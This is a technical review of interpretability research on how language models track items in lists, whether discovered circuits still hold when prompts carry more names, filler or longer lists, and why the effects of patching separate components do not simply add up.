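The measure of fit is Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 when the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. It is calculated by averaging the two distributions, measuring how far each is from that average in bits, and subtracting the mean of the two distances from 1. For example, if the model gives the patched position a probability of 20%, a prediction that gives it 100% scores 0.39.

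The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-2B on the music task. "Exact position" means that the positional term raises only group i_P, without the bell curve.

| Prediction | Answer is first item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Positional bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
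| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. The older account, which uses exact position alone, averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for equal probabilities. Position may still carry information, because the measure gives 0 to a confident prediction that misses completely, while equal probabilities over 20 groups always score at least 0.14.

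The formula also fits well for Gemma-2-2B on a sports task and for Qwen2.5-7B on both tasks, with scores from 0.92 to 0.95. These scores describe averages over many patches, so they don't measure how well the formula predicts the answer to any single prompt.

### Filler between the groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested longer, more natural prompts. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", that introduce no items to track, and inserted them between the 20 groups. The longest version had up to 500 tokens between consecutive groups, or about 10,000 in total.

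Gemma-2-2B's results on the box task hardly changed at first, even with ten times as many tokens. With more filler, the lexical mechanism explained fewer answers and the positional mechanism explained slightly more. There were also slightly more unexplained answers around the patched position, and they were more widely scattered. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Positional information remained more reliable in the second half.

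Adding more groups weakened the positional mechanism in the middle of the list, while adding a lot of filler weakened the lexical mechanism and made positional information less precise for the earlier groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these changes could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

However, the filler result comes from one small model, whose architecture may be partly responsible. Enouen and Galhotra note that half of Gemma-2's layers can attend only to the nearest 4,096 tokens. In a 10,000-token prompt, those layers can't attend directly from the question to the first half of the list.

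### Repeat tests in 2026

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, reproduced the pattern in Gemma-2-2B with ten groups. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers, so the replication is not fully independent. The researchers used only the prompts the model answered correctly, which were more than 98% of the total.

The researchers patched activations between pairs of prompts in both directions. The positional account predicted both answers for 24% of the pairs. They then searched for a large set of prompts in which the account worked for nearly every pair. Most of the prompts in this set asked about the first three groups or the last one. A model can thus answer almost perfectly while the published account of its mechanism fails for most pairs of prompts.

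Position in the list didn't fully determine where the account worked. When Li and colleagues selected prompts only by position, patching gave the predicted answer 90% of the time. Selecting them with a classifier trained on SAE features raised this to 98%.

Enouen and Galhotra, who did not work on the original paper, ran a much broader test. They patched 22 models on all ten tasks with 20 groups. Thirteen of the models use the same form of rotary position encoding (RoPE), a common way of giving attention information about token positions, in every layer. The other nine are hybrids that change or remove it in some layers. The table gives the percentage of answers that each mechanism explained in five of the models, averaged over all places in the list.

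| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three | Patch had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (standard) | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B (standard) | 26.2 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (standard) | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B (hybrid) | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-2B (hybrid) | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

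The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in every standard model, but either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism did in every hybrid. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had suggested that language models use a universal strategy for these tasks, but all nine of their models were standard. The three mechanisms do appear in the newer designs, but in different proportions.

No mechanism explained more than half of the answers in any of the 22 models. The patch also failed to change the answer in 40% of cases for Gemma-4-12B, so the test is much less informative about that model.

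### Noisier position or a takeover by other mechanisms

These results may mean that the positional mechanism keeps working in the middle of a long list but becomes less precise. The scattered answers support this reading, as does an experiment in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed competition from other mechanisms. They changed the second prompt so that either its question word or its answer was missing from the original list. The model then relied on position, and its answers spread out around the patched position.

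The formula's scores also support this reading. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve, without adding the other mechanisms, raises the average score on the music task from 0.44 to 0.76, about 60% of the way to the full formula's 0.95. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same change closes about three quarters of the gap. These shares probably overstate the role of noise, because a bell curve also gives some probability to the lexical and reflexive answers, and any prediction that spreads its probability scores higher on this measure.

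The other interpretation is that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms take over. Patching can make the model choose a group far from the patched position because that group contains the word from the second question. A blurred position alone wouldn't favor such a distant group. Leaving both mechanisms out of the formula also lowers the average score from 0.95 to 0.76, while using exact position lowers it only to 0.85.

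The formula shows how noise could cause the takeover. Suppose w_pos is 10, w_lex is 3, and the reflexive term is left out. If the bell curve has a width of 0.5 near the start of a 20-group list, its peak adds about 8 to the patched group's score, compared with 3 for the lexical group. A softmax over these scores gives the patched group a probability of about 99%.

If the positional signal has a width of 3 in the middle of the list, its peak adds only about 1.3. When the patch specifies group 10 and the lexical mechanism selects group 18, group 18 gets about 37% of the probability and group 10 gets about 7%. The lexical mechanism now dominates, although its weight is the same, because the positional signal covers more groups.

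Enouen and Galhotra found a similar relationship when they compared small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings but different position encodings. In a standard model, a linear classifier could identify an item's place in a list of 20 with 94.8% accuracy. In a hybrid that gave position information only to layers with a short attention span, accuracy was 82.7%. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers was also lower in the hybrid, at 0.14 compared with 0.30. Information about which object belonged in which box was equally easy to read in both models. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the hybrid learns to rely on the other mechanisms because its record of position is weaker, though they haven't tested this directly.

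The two models also did poorly on different tasks. Given four keys and asked for the value of one, the standard model was right 97.0% of the time and the hybrid 88.2%. When the keys shared two of their four words, accuracy fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. But on a task that asked for all the values stored under one key, the hybrid scored 80.8 and the standard model 35.0. A model that relies less on position may therefore be more sensitive to similarity between items than to the number it has to return.

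The main evidence against a simple noise explanation comes from *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a preprint from the company Efficient Computation. In each prompt, Ravulapalli and Chadha assigned a task to each of several entities, added 256 tokens of unrelated text, and then asked for one entity's task. They tested whether errors depended on the item's place in the list or on how much the entities' activation vectors overlapped, as ordinary interference would suggest.

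Place in the list predicted errors in all seven models. Given one failed trial and one successful trial, a prediction based on place alone picked out the failure 59% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding overlap improved this by less than half a percentage point. Wrong answers were no more likely than chance to belong to the entity with the most similar vector or to come from a neighbouring place in the list. The result for neighbouring places conflicts with the clustering that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

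Differences between the two experiments could explain this conflict. Ravulapalli and Chadha counted mistakes on ordinary prompts, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues recorded answers after patching, when the mechanisms disagreed. The smaller models in the newer study also recalled early items best and showed no recovery at the end of the list, possibly because the filler came between the list and the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that their comparison leaves out the lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

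Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted their formula only to lists of 20 groups. Fitting it separately at each length from three groups upwards could show how much of the takeover is due to noise. If only the bell curve widened, loss of precision would be enough to explain the change in the mixture. If the lexical and reflexive weights also rose, the model would be relying on those mechanisms more than loss of precision alone would explain.

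## Whether circuits survive extra names and filler text

A tester can find a circuit on light prompts, run it on heavier ones, and compare its faithfulness there with that of a circuit found on the heavier prompts. Rai and colleagues did this for 32 versions of four tasks: indirect object identification, entity binding (matching objects to boxes), addition, and completing a repeated sequence. They used GPT-2 small and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and left out tasks that a model did badly.

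For each version, they scored every connection with EAP-IG, a gradient estimate of the effect of patching it, and kept the top 5%, or about 1,600 of 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. They then ran each circuit on 200 test prompts from another version of the task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored below that version's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain, a margin with a median of 0.056.

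The totals given earlier (43 pairs of versions transferring both ways, 86 one way and 7 neither way) only partly concern load. In 61 of the 136 pairs, the versions differ in complexity, such as the number of names. In another 56, they differ only in which of eight boxes the question is about. None of the seven pairs that failed both ways compared a light version of a task with a heavier one. Three replaced names with letters, three moved the question, and the seventh compared three-name prompts with filler prompts in Llama, both of which are heavier versions of the two-name prompt.

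### A third name and a filler sentence

The table gives the EAP-IG results for indirect object identification. The filler prompts add a sentence such as "Mary was talking on the phone".

| Model | Circuit found on | Tested on two names | Tested on filler | Tested on three names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two names | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 small | Filler | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 small | Three names | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
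| Qwen2.5-7B | Two names | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Filler | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three names | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two names | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Filler | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three names | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On three-name prompts, the two-name circuit scores 0.14 below the three-name circuit in GPT-2 and Qwen, and 0.41 below it in Llama. On two-name prompts, the three-name circuit does about as well as the two-name circuit, or better. The filler sentence hurts the two-name circuit only in Llama, where it scores 0.83 against 0.98.

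Qwen and Llama provide better evidence because they get at least 98% of the three-name prompts right, far more than GPT-2 does. These prompts add a candidate and also repeat two of the three names, so the model has two names to rule out instead of one.

Changes that add no load can lower a circuit's score just as much. Rai and colleagues also swapped the order of "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause. On prompts with John first, the GPT-2 circuit found with Mary first scored 0.52, while the circuit found with John first scored 0.85. This gap is more than twice the gap from adding a third name. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also reports subtle differences between GPT-2's circuits for the two name orders, using SAE features instead of whole components. In Qwen and Llama, swapping the names lowered scores much less than adding a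 name did, so extra load is a more plausible cause of the loss in those models.

The results also depend partly on the method used to find the circuits. Rai and colleagues repeated part of the GPT-2 experiment by patching each connection directly instead of using EAP-IG. The two-name circuit scored 0.95 on filler prompts and 0.77 on three-name prompts, where the three-name circuit scored 1.06. The loss on three names is therefore not specific to EAP-IG. But the filler circuit scored 0.94 on two-name prompts, the same as the two-name circuit, whereas with EAP-IG it scored 0.18 lower than the two-name circuit.

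EAP, a cruder gradient estimate, was not useful for this comparison in GPT-2. Its two-name circuit scored 0.07 on two-name prompts. On three-name prompts, its three-name circuit scored −0.85, which is worse than ablating everything. Because these circuits don't explain the prompts they came from, they can't show whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts.

### Longer lists and later questions

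The entity-binding prompts come closer to a real sweep of load because they range from two to eight pairs of objects and boxes. In Qwen, the faithfulness of the two-pair circuit fell from 1.11 on two pairs to 0.68 on four, then stayed about level up to eight. In Llama, it rose from 0.65 on two pairs to 0.79 on eight. Circuits found on eight-pair prompts scored higher on those prompts, at 1.06 in Qwen and 0.92 in Llama, so in both models the two-pair circuit left out connections that help with longer lists. A tester who looked only at the two-pair circuit's scores would miss this and conclude that the circuit broke in Qwen and held up in Llama.

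The circuit found on eight pairs in Qwen scored 1.98 on two-pair prompts, meaning that its preference for the right answer, measured relative to the empty circuit, was almost twice as strong as the full model's. A transfer counts as failed only when the score is too low, so this one counts as a success even though the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour badly. The two-pair prompts were also harder for Qwen, which is only 68% accurate on them, compared with 98% with five pairs.

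The largest drop that Rai and colleagues describe comes from changing the position of the answer, with the list held at eight pairs. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.80 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The paper describes this as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results show that 0.93 is the score of the eighth-box circuit on eighth-box questions. The reported shortfall of 0.66 is correct as the difference between the two circuits on eighth-box questions, but it is not a drop in the first-box circuit's own score.

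Most of the loss comes at the very end of the list. The first-box circuit still scored 0.68 on questions about the seventh box. The last place in a list may be special, as it was in the retrieval experiments, where position controlled the answer best at the two ends. If so, a sweep that always asks about the last pair would measure something different from one that always asks about the second.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

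The filler sentence repeats Mary's name, which disrupts the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the original hand-built circuit on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The prompts repeat Mary's name either once ("Mary was happy") or twice ("Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench"). Their faithfulness score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

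| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model becomes less certain, while the circuit keeps giving the right name with about the same confidence. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the ablation. In the original circuit, ablation cuts off every path to the heads that detect repeated names except the one from the second "John", so they detect the repeated John but not the repeated Mary. The circuit then rules out John and outputs "Mary". In the full model, one of the heads that turn attention away from repeated names splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

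Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits contained all the heads of the original circuit and added connections from the extra words. The overlap in connections with the original circuit was 92% with one repetition of Mary and 85% with two. Their conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well is fair for its heads, most of which attended to much the same words as before. But the original circuit fails to explain the model's behaviour, because it does not show that the extra sentences weaken the model's preference for Mary.

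A tester who only looks for falling faithfulness would miss this kind of failure. The failure also depends on how the circuit is defined. Rai and colleagues' circuits consist of connections between components at all word positions, so ablation can't remove the second "Mary" from a head's input and leave the second "John". That is probably why their two-name circuit didn't outperform GPT-2 on filler prompts.

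### One circuit for two mechanisms

The circuit that Rai and colleagues found on a mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama was faithful to both tasks. The search had largely merged the two tasks' separate circuits. About 28% of the connections it found were in both of those circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the binding circuit, and 2% were in neither.

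In GPT-2, a circuit found on sequence completion scored −0.47 on indirect object identification, but one found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. A mixture doesn't always yield a circuit that scores well on both tasks. In Llama, a circuit found on a mixture of addition and binding, using the cruder EAP estimates, scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding.

To avoid such mixtures, Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They set the number of groups but did not specify which prompts belonged together. In all three models, the three-name prompts formed their own group. Two-name and filler prompts shared a group in Qwen but separated completely in Llama, which fits the finding that filler hurt the two-name circuit only in Llama.

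However, circuits in separate groups can still behave alike. The method also separated two-number from three-number addition in Llama, but the two-number circuit scored 0.90 on three-number prompts, the same as the three-number circuit, and the reverse transfer was just as good. The two circuits had an overlap (the number of connections they share divided by the number in either one) of only 0.36, lower than in six of the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction.

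### Many circuits for one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that differences between circuits often come from the search used to find them, not from the model. Its main experiment uses a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The words come from one of four bands, defined by how often they occur in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran the search three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

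The search removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. In the largest model, the band made little difference, since circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37 and two circuits from the same band had an overlap of 0.39. Similarly, Rai and colleagues found that circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts had an overlap of 0.58, hardly more than the median of 0.54 to 0.55 for pairs of versions that transferred in at least one direction. Pairs that transferred in neither direction had a median of 0.45.

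The researchers then tested whether the connections found in only one band help more on that band than on the others. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the other conditions. Transfer efficiency is the second number divided by the first, here 0.97. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models, and from 0.94 to 0.99 in a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject.

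A search can return different connections for the same computation when two routes through the network carry the same information and either is sufficient. A search that removes connections one by one will delete whichever route it tests first, then keep the other because the output now depends on it. Slightly different prompts can change which route it keeps.

The researchers also gathered evidence that doesn't depend on circuits. They took the model's internal state at the last word of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, so these models represent the answer in much the same way for rare and common words.

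High transfer is informative only if the method can also detect separate mechanisms. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required the model to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came next, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on the other layers. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. The transfer efficiency was −0.06, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

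The main experiment varies word frequency, not load, and the task needs only one rule. One additional test, on the 160-million-parameter model, comes closer to a load test. The researchers removed the ten distractors and searched again. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Tested without distractors | Tested with ten distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without distractors | 82.7 | 80.4 |
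| Circuit found with ten distractors | 88.9 | 92.4 |
| Full model | 88.4 | 98.7 |

The reported transfer efficiency is 96.7%, which matches the average of 80.4/82.7 and 88.9/92.4. These ratios compare each circuit's score on the other kind of prompt with its score on the prompts it came from. The rule that Rai and colleagues use gives a quite different result. On prompts with distractors, the circuit found without them is 12 points less accurate than the circuit found with them, reaching 81% of the full model's accuracy instead of 94%. The circuit found with distractors works on both kinds of prompt.

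This is the same one-way pattern as with two and three names. The two papers disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. They interpret the same pattern differently, one as evidence of a shared mechanism and the other as a possible sign of different mechanisms.

### Nearly separate circuits that both work

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the same task. They trained a search to find connections that solve the task with all other connections set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same ones. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

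As they searched for more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and could find other good circuits after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that a task has no unique mechanism and that each circuit is one valid version among many. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets similar variation as one mechanism that a search can capture in several ways. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and differ partly over whether "mechanism" means a set of connections or the computation those connections perform.

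The intact model may not use each of these circuits in the form the search found. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46%. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the network disrupts the second circuit when they run together. The search also requires only that "Mary" scores higher than "John", which a circuit can achieve without matching the model's logit difference. Still, the result shows that many circuits can score perfectly on light prompts. Some of them may fail on heavier prompts for reasons unrelated to any change in the model.

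### Interpreting a failed transfer

When a two-name circuit does badly on three-name prompts and a new circuit does well, the old one lacks connections that matter for three names, at least for the chosen circuit size and ablation method. The model may do something different with three names, or it may always use the missing connections, which the search dropped because other connections were sufficient for two names. In the second case, the original circuit was incomplete, and the model's mechanism may not have changed.

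Adding the missing connections back can help distinguish these cases. If they improve the circuit on both three-name prompts and fresh two-name prompts, the first search probably missed part of a shared mechanism. If they help only with three names, they probably do something that two-name prompts don't require, such as ruling out a second name. This test works only if the two-name circuit can still improve, so the tester may have to start from a smaller set of connections that both circuits share.

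Another check is to repeat the search on several samples of two-name prompts. If some of the resulting circuits transfer and others don't, the failure depends on which connections the search happened to keep. If all of them fail by a similar amount, a real difference between the prompts is more likely, though it may add to the old mechanism rather than replace it. If the old connections no longer affected the answer on heavy prompts, that would be evidence of a replacement. The one-way transfers from three names to two suggest an addition instead, since the circuits that work for three names still contain enough to handle two.

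## Why the effects of patched components do not add up

Most circuit searches score one component or connection at a time. These scores can be a poor guide to the effect of changing several components together, which is usually what happens when a prompt increases the load. The scores can also be low for a component that matters only when another one fails.

### Either-or and both-needed components

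Suppose a model's output is 1 when it gives the right answer and 0 when it doesn't, and two components help produce the right answer. If either component is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the model needs both, removing either one lowers the output to 0, and removing the other as well has no further effect.

The cross-interaction of two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

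| | Removing A | Removing B | Removing both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Single scores miss the either-or pair altogether, and they count the loss from the both-needed pair twice.

GPT-2 small contains milder versions of both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a year after 1732. They removed MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention layers, by replacing their outputs with the average. Removing MLP 1 lowered the model's preference for later years by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. MLP 0 and MLP 2 had a cross-interaction of −0.391, probably because MLP 2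 uses the output of MLP 0.

### Patching in two directions

A single component can also interact with the rest of the network. Let a be the original prompt, a′ the altered prompt, and M(a) and M(a′) a component's activations on each. Y(a) is the output of an ordinary run on a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the network runs on a but the component takes its activation from a′. A tester can remove the component's information from the original run or restore it in the altered run:

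removal effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

restoration effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The removal effect minus the restoration effect is the interaction effect,

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

It compares the component's effect when everything else processes the original prompt with its effect when everything else processes the altered one.

INT has the opposite sign from the one in the table. In the either-or case, removing A has no effect, but restoring A alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so INT is −1. In the both-needed case, removing A has an effect of 1 and restoring it alone has no effect, so INT is +1.

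For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head with activations from a prompt containing three unrelated names. Restoring head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), which copies "Mary" to the output, raised the logit difference by 2.58, while removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29. Removing head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, lowered the difference by 1.08, but restoring it raised the difference by only 0.02 because its information is of little use unless other heads' information is also present.

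The two directions can therefore produce very different rankings of the heads. The table gives the rank correlation between them. These scores come from actual patching, so errors in gradient estimates do not affect them.

| Task and altered prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
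| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later years | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two GPT-2 small results for indirect objects are the best evidence that the altered prompt matters, because both use the same model and task. The disagreement can also grow when the prompts stay the same, as it does in the larger GPT-2 models.

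### When the interaction is small

Let Ψ be the function that turns the activations at one point in the network into the output. Switching from a′ to a changes those activations by δ_M through the component and by δ_B through everything that bypasses it. The four runs in the formula for INT are the four combinations of making or not making these two changes. If Ψ is linear apart from a constant, the change δ_M always has the same effect, so INT is 0. If Ψ is curved, the effect depends on whether the network has also made the change δ_B. This gives the bound

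|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

where ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives and the maximum covers the region between the four runs.

In the earlier example with the output c × d, INT is 1 if both c and d go from 0 on the altered prompt to 1 on the original. If both go from 0.5 to 1, INT is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how INT depends on δ_M by gradually moving the patched activations of six GPT-2 heads towards their values on the altered prompt. The size of INT was roughly proportional to the distance from those values.

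Linearity also explains why most of the compiled Tracr programs showed almost no interaction. Tracr stores different variables along perpendicular directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of two changes therefore usually add, unless one operation combines both variables, for example by comparing two counts.

### From pairs to larger sets

For a set C of components, let Y(C) be the output on the original prompt after removing every component in C, and let Y(∅) be the output with nothing removed. The joint effect is

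Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ removal effects + Σ cross-interactions

where the second sum covers every subset of C with at least two members. Pairs alone may not be enough. If any one of three components can produce the answer, removing one or two of them has no effect, and removing all three has an effect of 1. All the single effects and pairwise interactions are 0, and the three-way interaction is 1.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components. The 26 heads in the published circuit for indirect object identification form 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets of two or more heads. All 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs.

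Interactions between large groups of heads can change the result of a standard circuit test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads lowered it less on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain the result. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so the cross-interaction between the two groups was −2.52.

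The circuit's faithfulness score reflects only the loss of 1.44. It does not show that the same heads outside the circuit push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit stops working.

### Backup heads

Three heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues found that other heads took over part of this work when the name movers were removed, and called eight of them backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured this compensation. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs during the removal lowered the difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

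Later work found similar compensation beyond this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. The compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), so ablating that layer alone would show only about 30% of its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that many late heads show partial compensation across model sizes and families.

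However, the label "backup" covers several kinds of behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2 did behave like a backup, and its removal effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

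The largest of these changes was in head 10.7, which isn't one of the labelled backups. This head suppresses the correct name in the intact model, but its removal effect rose from −1.25 to 0.27 once the name movers were removed. That change of 1.52 is larger than the combined change in all eight labelled backups, about 1.06. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from a head that no longer suppresses the correct name.

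Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is generally what happens. They gave four language models statements to label true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the signal for the answer. They then changed these core neurons by a controlled amount, λ. At λ = 1, a core neuron keeps its original value. At λ = −1, it takes its value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is the midpoint. The contribution of a later component r, such as a single neuron, roughly followed a straight line:

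E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

When γ_r is negative, weakening the core signal by lowering λ from 1 to 0 raises the later component's contribution by −γ_r. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Because of this rise, the separate effects don't add up, even though the weights stay the same and no dormant component switches on. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads in the indirect-object circuit. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

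Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the tested range, but it doesn't establish that the response is exactly linear, and the line no longer fits beyond λ = −1. The evidence also comes mainly from one task, measured at one token. Still, Gong and colleagues likewise found that removing more name movers gradually increased the backups' response, and that the backups already contributed to the answer in the intact model.

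### What this implies for a heavier input

None of these results shows that interactions grow with the number of active features. A longer prompt adds no attention heads, so the number of pairs of heads stays the same. If the components are active SAE entries, the number of pairs does rise with the number of entries, from 1,225 pairs for 50 entries to 4,950 for 100. But many of those pairs may not interact, and positive and negative interactions can cancel.

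A heavier prompt can raise the curvature bound if it makes more of the activation differ between the original and altered prompts. But the bound is only an upper limit, so the actual interaction may stay the same or shrink.

No published experiment seems to have measured interactions while varying the number of features active on the input. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) came closest in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, where they instead varied the number of features they edited. For each prompt, they took the 16 SAE entries with the largest activations at one layer, removed random subsets of them, and tried to predict the output by adding up the individual effects. Across three models and six tasks, the sum typically failed to account for 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation in the output.

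These low figures don't rule out strong interactions. In the either-or example, if the experimenter keeps or removes each component at random with equal probability, the best additive prediction leaves only a third of the variation unexplained. Yet removing each component alone gives no indication of what happens when both are removed.

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 1B with 6 to 20 edited entries. The table gives the percentage of variation that the sum did not explain.

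| Task | 6 entries (15 pairs) | 20 entries (190 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than comparison | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Indirect objects | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Copying a name | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The number of pairs rose almost thirteenfold while the missed share at most doubled, so the number of pairs is a poor predictor of the error's size. Editing more entries also changes the activation more, which may explain part of the rise in the missed share. In a separate test, removing only half of each entry's contribution lowered the missed share in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

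*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) also varies the number of removed features, in a network trained on data from individual cells. Removing two related SAE features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the shortfall was larger for groups of three. The paper calls this redundancy, but in the first table of this section, a joint effect below the sum occurs when both components are needed. Comparing the measured effects is therefore safer than comparing the labels.

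The work on counterweights suggests two ways that load could change patching scores without a new mechanism. If extra text halves the core signal, taking λ from 1 to 0.5, a counterweight's contribution rises by −γ_r/2. Load can also change the strength of an ablation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is beyond a full reversal. If extra text changes the activations to 5 and 4, zeroing the neuron corresponds to λ = −9, so the same ablation is far more extreme relative to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues didn't vary load, so both effects remain predictions.

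### Remedies and where they fail

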